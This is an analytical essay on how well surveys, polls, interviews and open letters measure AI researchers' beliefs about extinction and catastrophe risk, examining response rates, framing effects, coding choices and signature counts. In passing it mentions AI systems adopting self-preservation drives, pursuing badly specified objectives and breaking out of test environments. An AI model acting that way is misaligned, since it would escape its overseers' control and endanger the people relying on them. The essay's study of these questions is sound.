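In 2024, nine out of ten people ignored or declined the survey invitation. If their views differ from those of the people who responded, the results misrepresent the group that was invited.

The possible error has limits, which anyone can work out without knowing what the missing people think. Call the response rate *r*, and call the share of respondents who gave at least 10% *p*. The unknown share among everyone else is *q*. The true share of the whole list is then

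*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

Since *q* must lie between 0 and 1, the true share must lie between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.51, the share of people on the list who give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance could, on this evidence alone, be anywhere from 5.1% to 95.1%.

Neither extreme is believable, but the formula also shows which claims would hold under a moderate bias. If 25% of the non-respondents would have given at least 10%, about half the rate among respondents, the total would be 27.6%. "At least a quarter of the authors" would still be true, which makes it the safer claim. "Half of AI researchers", as Portfolio summarised the result elsewhere on its site, would be false if non-respondents were even two percentage points less likely than respondents to give 10% or more.

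AI Impacts has tried to show that the bias is small. In its *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey, Grace points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People who opened the survey could see just three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any.

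About 95% of the people who started the survey reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Sceptics quitting partway through therefore can't explain the median, but this calculation doesn't account for the larger group who never started.

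The best evidence against the idea that worried activists produced the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment comes from respondents who had given the subject little thought. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so AI safety researchers can't be more than a small part of the sample.

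AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. Women answered at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the list. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to answer, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

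Some researchers do decline the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined because many questions were written from the point of view of people worried about existential risk. Grace knows of a few such cases and cites a tiny informal poll suggesting such people might account for 10% of non-respondents. Suppose this is right, that all of them would have answered below 10%, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The 2024 share would then fall only from 51% to about 46%.

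The harder case is a researcher who doesn't object to the survey but thinks speculating about the future of AI is a waste of time. They could delete an email about "the future of AI progress" without suspecting that the survey asked about extinction. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly similarly suggested that many researchers weren't very concerned about AI risk, might never have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. It is somewhat reassuring that some respondents had thought little about the issue, but even they were willing to spend a quarter of an hour on AI's future. The 2026 review of forecasting methods warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and it isn't clear whether they would see more danger or less.

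The 10% response rate is a problem even though it is not unusual for a survey of this size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that those sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about that rate, and the UCL survey of AI researchers got 4%. Grace also criticises the UCL researchers for apparently excluding 20% of their completed surveys. AI Impacts itself set aside 23% of its responses in 2024, but it did so to remove people who should not have been invited.

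### Other groups and other catastrophes

People closer to AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The figures cover only attendees who agreed to make their answers public. Like the Harvard audience, they had chosen to come to an event on the subject, and many may not do technical research.

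Forecasters with good records gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament that asked for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. Medians varied by field among the 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk, and the AI experts' median was 3%. The median among 88 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Some of the difference between 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25% must come from the questions, because the tournament counted only extinction while the safety leaders' question included disempowerment. But the AI experts and the superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians still differed by a factor of about eight.

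A panel can also report large probabilities for disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT study, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if things went on as usual. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the study counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One very bad hurricane can pass the financial threshold, so a person could expect several of these catastrophes and still give extinction no chance.

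The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. In late 2025, MIT ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. This helps people catch their own mistakes, but it also means that the 272 final answers are not independent.

The panel's answers can't be combined into one probability of catastrophe without knowing how far the 18 risks overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The combined figure should be lower because the risks do overlap. A cyberattack, for example, could also count as a failure of AI security or a misuse of dangerous capabilities. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed sensible precautions, but two of those were environmental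 harm and "inequality & unemployment", which are not what most people mean when they talk about fear of AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel set its threshold between these levels. In late spring it asked experts and forecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. A Bloomberg article, which appeared in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), rated the panel the best of the known attempts to forecast such things. The article concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone, but that the odds were worryingly high.

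Many of the panel's questions are also conditional on how fast AI advances. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. In 2025 it asked its panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a rapid course. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that these are different things. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but nobody would have given rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute agreed and reworded the result to match the original question.

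The table puts the extinction-level answers beside the MIT panel's.

| Group | Outcome | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | median 25% |
| AI authors, 2024 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | none | median 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | median 0.38% |
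| MIT panel, 2025 | over a million deaths, US$100 billion in losses, or similar | five years | at least 10% for each of 18 risks |

### Whether researchers have a probability to report

Everything so far assumes that a researcher who writes 5% had something like 5% in mind before being asked. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, published a post about researchers' estimates, and someone objected in a reply that many researchers have no stable probability in mind. On this view, they make up a number to fill in the form and might write a quite different one the next day.

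The framing effects support the objection. A person with a settled probability shouldn't give a lower figure because there are four other boxes to fill in. A 2022 survey of computational linguists is also suggestive. Grace and colleagues report that only 36% of respondents agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Yet most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or disempowerment, which is worse. The comparison isn't clean, because the two groups differ and only about 5% of the linguists responded. But many people who would call an outcome implausible in words may still write 5% when they have to give a number.

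Steady survey results don't show that individual researchers' answers are meaningful. AI Impacts can point out that the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although thousands of different people answered. But if every researcher picked an answer at random from the same set, the median would still hardly change, and the answers would be worthless. The results haven't been perfectly steady either. A separate survey in 2019, which took its names from the same two conferences that AI Impacts was then using, got a median of 2% for the same outcome.

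It would help more to know whether the same people give the same answers over time. The organisers of the 2019 survey went back to some of the researchers who had responded in 2016. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the panel's combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change in such a small group. This result covers only dates, and only the group's average, so individual forecasts could have moved by decades in opposite directions and cancelled one another out.

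The public data from the 2023 survey allow a better test that would take almost no effort. Nearly every respondent gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome early in the survey and another for extinction or disempowerment at the end. If people who gave a high number the first time usually did so again, they must have some underlying opinion, even if the wording pushes their answers up or down. A weak correlation would suggest that they were guessing.

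The most direct test would be to ask the same researchers the same question twice, a few weeks apart. Kauk did something like this with 241 language models, asking each the general question five times. Only about half of the variation between single answers reflected lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest was variation between runs. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as beliefs, and suspects that they partly echo the published surveys. Researchers may well be more consistent than the models, but we shouldn't assume they are.

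Shendruk argues instead that p(doom) figures have no data behind them, which could be true even of someone who gives the same figure for years. Grace largely concedes this and asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because people often used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false.

That defence works even if most researchers have only a vague range in mind. Someone who might say 3% on one day and 15% on another would never answer zero, but would only sometimes be in the group that gives at least 10%, so the 51% from 2024 could easily have been several points higher or lower.

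## Asking about worries, priorities and policy

Researchers may know what worries them about AI even if they have no settled probability of extinction. In mid-2024, social scientists at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk. Five months later, in 51% of the answers to the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two results are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about something else.

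### Who answered the UCL survey

The UCL team had no ready list of AI researchers, so it made one from an online archive of preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. It collected 165,226 authors from papers posted in four AI-related fields between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed a random sample of 99,516. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the survey.

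| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The professional standard they cite allows researchers to count partial responses, but the 3% comes from the people in the last row, who were fewer than one in 25 of those invited. The team analysed only completed surveys with a ticked consent box, which seems to explain the exclusions that Grace criticised.

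The UCL list is broader than the AI Impacts list of authors at leading venues. It includes scientists from other fields who apply AI, and social scientists who study it. A quarter of respondents said their job did not mostly involve AI. Only 23% worked in industry or government, so we can't learn much from the survey about staff at the frontier laboratories.

### Sorting the worries

The team tried software that groups answers by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher went through a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three, so the percentages in the full table add up to about 137%. These are some of those percentages.

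| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | false or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing human labour | 7.1% |
| Hype | exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
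| Existential risk | catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | no concern about AI | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. The paper separates "misuse" from malicious use, but its example of misuse is a worry that AI could be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. The team reports no check on whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

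The ranking also depends on how many categories the answers are split into. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, wrote for Responsible AI UK that existential risk didn't make the top ten concerns. But an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went into a separate category, although AI Impacts treats permanent and severe disempowerment as comparable to extinction. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. Since one answer could fall into several of them, the share of people who gave any such answer is between 4% and 12%.

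Merging categories in the same way would also raise the count for concerns about how people use AI. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, still about twice as many as the broadest count for dangerous advanced AI. The UCL team is right that far more researchers named harms from people's use of AI than harms AI might cause by itself.

Karanam also reports that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. This doesn't support the idea that people who build AI commercially are less worried about extinction, although "industry" here covers far more than a few frontier laboratories.

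### Why 3% and 51% need not conflict

A researcher might worry most about misinformation because it is already happening, yet still give extinction or disempowerment a 15% chance. They would count toward AI Impacts' 51% but not UCL's 3%. The reverse would be true of someone who gave extinction a 2% chance but named it as their greatest worry.

The UCL survey suggests how much a single answer leaves out. When respondents ticked possible harms on a list, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But in the open question, only 4% mentioned privacy, about 1% mentioned security, and about 1% mentioned fraud. Many people evidently thought these harms were real but wrote about something else in the open question.

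A very serious worry can also fall outside "existential risk". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen made by a bad actor using AI. UCL's coders would probably have classed that answer as malicious use, the same category as a worry about fake reviews.

The surveys also differ in population, date and response rate, and nobody knows how much of the gap this explains. Asking the same people both kinds of question would help. Cybernews, an online publication, did roughly that with 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 20.4% chose misalignment as the greatest risk of the next ten years. More chose misuse by people (37.9%) or structural effects such as the concentration of power (28.2%).

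According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than 40% of the same respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Even if everyone who chose misalignment was among them, that leaves about a fifth of the sample who gave catastrophe at least 10% and did not pick misalignment as the greatest risk. (Some of them presumably expected the catastrophe to come from misuse.)

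The poll is too small to support many more conclusions. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points on a result near 40%. Neither news report explains how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people it invited. Cybernews ran the poll from 1 to 9 October, weeks after Coxon's resignation, when people with strong feelings about AI risk had more reason than usual to reply.

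Cybernews grouped the risks broadly, while UCL divided free answers into dozens of categories. The difference between the 20.4% and the 4% UCL found in 2024 therefore doesn't show that concern about misalignment has multiplied.

Alliancy's opening also omits a condition when it reports that nearly two thirds of respondents found it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. The question was about AI that can improve itself, which about a quarter of respondents thought already existed. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is decades away could still have called it a plausible threat if it came sooner.

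### The case against each question

O'Donovan and colleagues see little value in asking for probabilities. They think doing so treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it's important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

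The objection about privileged knowledge is a good one against treating a median of 10% as a measurement of the danger, but it is much weaker when the aim is only to find out what researchers believe. The objection about hidden disagreement applies mainly to the median, since the full range of answers shows the disagreement.

A question about people's greatest worry shows only which worry they rank first, not how worried they are. If a wave of AI fraud led half of the people who had named existential risk to name fraud instead, the 3.4% would fall to 1.7%, although nobody had become less worried about extinction. The share could also stay at 3.4% while everyone became more worried about every risk.

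O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. But in the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. O'Donovan's team didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind. Even so, people who worry first about how others use AI, as most do, don't necessarily think it will stay ordinary.

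People who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% versus 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Expecting AGI may make people worry about it, but the great majority of those who expected it named other worries.

### Does familiarity make people worry?

Field suspects that some researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments for concern. The 77% of his respondents who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks may not all have been worried themselves, since a person could agree out of a sense of professional duty. (The abstract gives 78%.)

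Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the figure should be at least 37%. In his detailed results, 37% knew at least a little about the idea, including 21% who knew it well or fairly well. The other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

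People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some differences look bigger as percentages. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

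This correlation may arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, because worried people look for the arguments, or because something else, such as joining an AI safety fellowship, leads to both. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, but only about 20 people in the sample knew instrumental convergence well, so a few specialists could produce much of the correlation.

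Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading a short text changes people's opinions about AI risk. He randomly assigned each person one of four texts and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. One text was Stuart Russell's summary of the worry about alignment, and another was a news article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people reacted similarly to texts with very different messages.

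This is evidence against the idea that a few pages of argument will convert sceptics. It doesn't show that knowledge has no effect, because five minutes of reading is very different from years of study. Also, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each text had perhaps 20 readers, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

A sceptic could draw the opposite inference from the same data, and it would be no better than Field's. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with concepts from practical machine learning, so the sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand engineering.

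Most participants were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. Many participants had apparently reached this conclusion without knowing the term.

### What 25 interviews add

Interviews can let people explain their views, which surveys rarely do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

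Their main reason was that it would speed up everything else. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better AI systems, which then do the work even faster. In 18 of the interviews, participants said this would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that regulators and the public couldn't keep up. Someone who names automated AI research as their biggest worry may be thinking about extinction, a concentration of power or a surge in cyberattacks, and only a follow-up question would show which.

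The 20 out of 25 figure can't be generalized to 80% of AI researchers, and Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus in the field. The team invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections or recommendations from earlier participants. The team also sought out people who disagreed, but anyone who agrees to talk for most of an hour about AI improving itself probably considers the subject important. Claude, an AI model, helped sort the participants' positions for the paper's charts.

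*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) summarizes the finding by saying that researchers at top AI companies are worried about automating "one job above all others: their own". Readers could easily read this as a fear of unemployment, but the loss of jobs or human relevance came up as a concern in only six of the 25 interviews.

The interviews also suggest that a researcher's workplace affects what they are willing to say. Participants at frontier companies reported that their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that the company encouraged these discussions. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If these experiences are common, academics may understate their concern in public, while company staff may feel some pressure to express more belief in AI's power than they have.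 Participants at the companies also said that firm believers often leave universities to work there, so the difference may come more from who joins the companies than from what they learn on the job.

Although participants agreed about the danger, they were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crossed them. Some thought that any limit precise enough to enforce would miss the real danger. Almost all favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

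### Benefits, risks and the pace of development

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. The British public was much less enthusiastic in 2023, when 57% thought the benefits at least matched the risks and 28% thought the risks were greater. But the 87% isn't the share of researchers who are relaxed about AI, because it can include people who think the benefits and risks are both enormous.

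Many researchers seem to think roughly that. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped people statistically by their patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were mostly positive and 9.5% were sceptical. These groups don't show how many feared extinction, since someone who expects mass unemployment could also call the risks high.

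Preferences about the speed of AI development are a separate matter. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want the greatest possible speed, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. The respondents who wanted speed may not be the same ones who named those worries, but not everyone who takes AGI seriously wants to slow down.

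In the Cybernews poll, a small majority wanted either to slow the development of frontier AI (39.2%) or to pause it temporarily (15.7%). Another 25.5% would have kept the current pace. This doesn't necessarily show a rise in caution since the UCL survey, because opposing maximum speed is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown, and the poll asked specifically about the most advanced systems.

Other policy questions are too easy to agree with. O'Donovan and colleagues mention another result from the survey of 475 AI researchers that Brookings cited: 77% gave priority to AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over the direct pursuit of AGI. This result is hard to interpret because hardly anyone would favor an unacceptable profile. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts is more informative. The experts were more optimistic about AI than the public was but, like the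 public, they wanted more regulation.

### Asking about fear itself

None of the published accounts of these surveys includes a question about how afraid AI researchers feel. UCL's question comes closest, because worry is at least partly a feeling. Karanam writes that the team asked researchers "what keeps them up at night", but the answers show only what people worry about, not how much. Someone who was only slightly worried could have answered "hype" or "bias".

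The written answers don't show how many people are worried. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing about AI concerned them, but the question assumes that everyone has a worry, and 542 of the 4,260 people in the analysis left the box blank. Some of them may have had no worries to report, while others may not have wanted to type an answer.

A survey could measure fear directly by asking, "How fearful are you of what AGI might do in the future?" The psychologists who asked people how fearful they were of getting various illnesses used a similar question. Respondents could answer on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", then say on how many days in the past month they had felt afraid. Together, the two answers would distinguish somebody who is briefly terrified after reading an alarming essay from somebody who feels mild dread every day.

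The same respondents should also give a probability for an existential outcome. Researchers could then check whether AI experts' fear rises with the probability they give, or whether the two are as loosely connected as in the study of illness. It would be best for an outside organisation to survey frontier-laboratory staff anonymously, since many might not want their employer to know their answers.

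The results would also need a comparison group, because some people are anxious about everything and many people outside AI also work on frightening subjects. Climate scientists and virologists could answer the same questions about the dangers they study. If a fifth of AI researchers felt afraid on most days, and a fifth of climate scientists and virologists did too, the AI researchers' fear would still be real, but it would look less unusual.

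## Reading open letters and joint statements

Surveys have reached few people at the frontier laboratories, but more than a thousand people there signed an open letter in July 2026. Signatures are harder to interpret than survey answers because a person can only sign or not sign, so a missing signature could mean that someone disagrees with the letter or never heard of it.

Five questions help establish how much a signature reveals.

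1. What does the text commit a signer to? (Headlines and press releases don't count, since nobody signed those.)
2. Whom did the organisers ask?
3. Who signed, and did anyone check?
4. What share of the relevant group signed?
5. What could signing have cost these people, or gained them?

| Text | What signers asked for | Who could sign | Signatures at launch | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | a halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | anyone | over 1,100 | 31,810 (August 2026) |
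| Extinction statement, May 2023 | making the prevention of extinction by AI a global priority | experts and public figures | over 300 | – |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | freedom for laboratory staff to raise concerns about risk | current and former laboratory staff | 13 | – |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | anyone | over 700 | 134,015 (August 2026) |
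| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for building the tools to slow AI development | staff of frontier AI companies | 1,134 | 1,324 (2 August 2026) |

Most of the launch counts come from news reports. The count for the pause letter is from Fortune (2023), and the one for the extinction statement is from Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing 'Risk of Extinction From AI'*. The other news reports are AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The two largest totals come from the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangers from advanced AI, organised both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The last count is from Simon Willison's weblog.

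Sources disagree on how many signatures the pause letter received. Two MIT students wrote in spring 2023 that it had over 50,000, but *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the number at more than 30,000 a year after the letter was published. The Future of Life Institute says it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names, so the higher figure may include names that later failed these checks.

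### A claim about risk or a request for a policy

People who agree about a danger can still disagree about what to do, and people can support the same action for different reasons. The Statement on Superintelligence contains only a request. A signer might fear extinction, or might just think the public should decide whether anyone builds superintelligence.

The statement's supporters disagree about what they requested. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". It also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "experts want to ban it". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

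*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a milder demand but a stronger claim about the danger. Its signers, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former AI laboratory employees, wrote that they understood the serious risks of AI, including loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They asked companies for four commitments, which would not slow AI development but would all help employees criticise their employers and report concerns without retaliation.

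The pause letter made a precise request but raised a broad set of worries. It warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs or take control of our civilisation. Someone worried only about jobs could sincerely have signed it. The organisers later explained what they meant, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) begins by warning that these explanations need not reflect the signers' views.

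"Pacing the Frontier" says there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research. Its signers did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

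The day after the letter appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it unmistakably showed many employees "are terrified of what might happen next". That goes well beyond the text, which doesn't mention fear or extinction, or specify how large the "real risk" is. Mowshowitz calls part of the wording "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approves of the ambiguity because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if built soon, complained about the same vagueness. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments today, while some signers meant machines that wipe out humanity.

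The signers' own comments cover much of that range, though the total counts every signature equally. Only 70 of the 1,134 people who signed at launch left a comment, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. Elsewhere, an OpenAI employee who was proud to have signed said he was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligences.

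### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the pause letter's earliest signers why they had signed. Both were MIT students writing for a course, and the paper was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find, plus nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, through interviews or online forms, and they spoke personally with 21 signers.

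Almost none of these people had signed hoping to get a six-month pause. Some liked the idea but thought it was unrealistic, and others didn't want a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

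They signed anyway to draw attention to the issue. Some hoped to alert regulators or the public, and others hoped to give companies an excuse to be more careful. Every signer Struckman and Kupiec heard from agreed that AI development was moving too fast, so the signatures were reasonably good evidence of a general wish for caution, though poor evidence of support for the specific remedy.

The letter's warning about losing control of civilisation matched the signers' reasons even less well. A few shared its focus on existential risk, including James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Many more talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the concentration of power and careless engineering. Vardi told the students that doomsday was "not upon us", but declined to say whether it was coming.

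People don't list everything they believe in an interview, so these interviews don't show that most signers thought extinction impossible. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), was among those interviewed in April 2023. He worried about propaganda and about engineers releasing systems they hadn't tested properly, but also about machines that pursue an objective their makers specified badly. A month later he signed the extinction statement.

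Struckman and Kupiec also report most reasons with words such as "many" and "several", so readers can't work out from their paper what fraction of even these 37 people feared extinction. About three quarters of the people they emailed didn't take part. Those who did may have been the ones with reservations to explain, or the ones most eager to promote the cause. The students were open about the small sample, and they let interviewees approve how the paper presented them. That approval protects against misquotation but not against either selection bias.

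### Counting signatures without a denominator

By August 2026 the Statement on Superintelligence had more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter. Anyone could sign either text, so the difference doesn't measure a change in how worried AI researchers were. The superintelligence statement started with about 700 names, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and the Future of Life Institute advertised more than 15,000 by the end of that day. Most of that growth must have come from the general public.

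Estimating how common a view is among researchers requires dividing the number of researchers who signed by the total number of researchers. If all 300 or so launch signers of the extinction statement had been among the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts contacted in 2023, they would have made up about 1.5% of that list. The actual share was smaller because the signers included climate scientists, philosophers and a congressman.

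A small share of researchers can sign a statement even if a large share are worried, so the 1.5% figure does not show that only a fringe is worried. On the general question in AI Impacts' survey that year, about 620 people gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. That is twice as many people as signed the statement at launch, even though most people invited to take the survey did not respond.

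Organisers can also choose a denominator that makes support look high. The Center for AI Safety announced that the two most cited computer scientists had both signed the extinction statement. That is a 100% signing rate in a group of only two, and nobody would have mentioned this group if both had refused to sign.

Labels also affect the count. The Center for AI Safety lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "AI Scientists", but the head of OpenAI and its chief technology officer at the time as "Other Notable Figures". Tallies by employer can mislead because signers change jobs. No leaders of Meta signed the Center's statement in 2023, but Dawn Song did, as a professor at Berkeley. By 2026 she was a vice-president at Meta and signed "Pacing the Frontier" too, so part of the apparent shift at Meta is due to a change in staff.

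### What share of laboratory staff signed

"Pacing the Frontier" is the best of the five for estimating a share, because only people at frontier AI companies could sign and the size of those companies is roughly known. On the evening of 28 July, the day it appeared, Andrew Trask searched its website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

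| Company | Signatures | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
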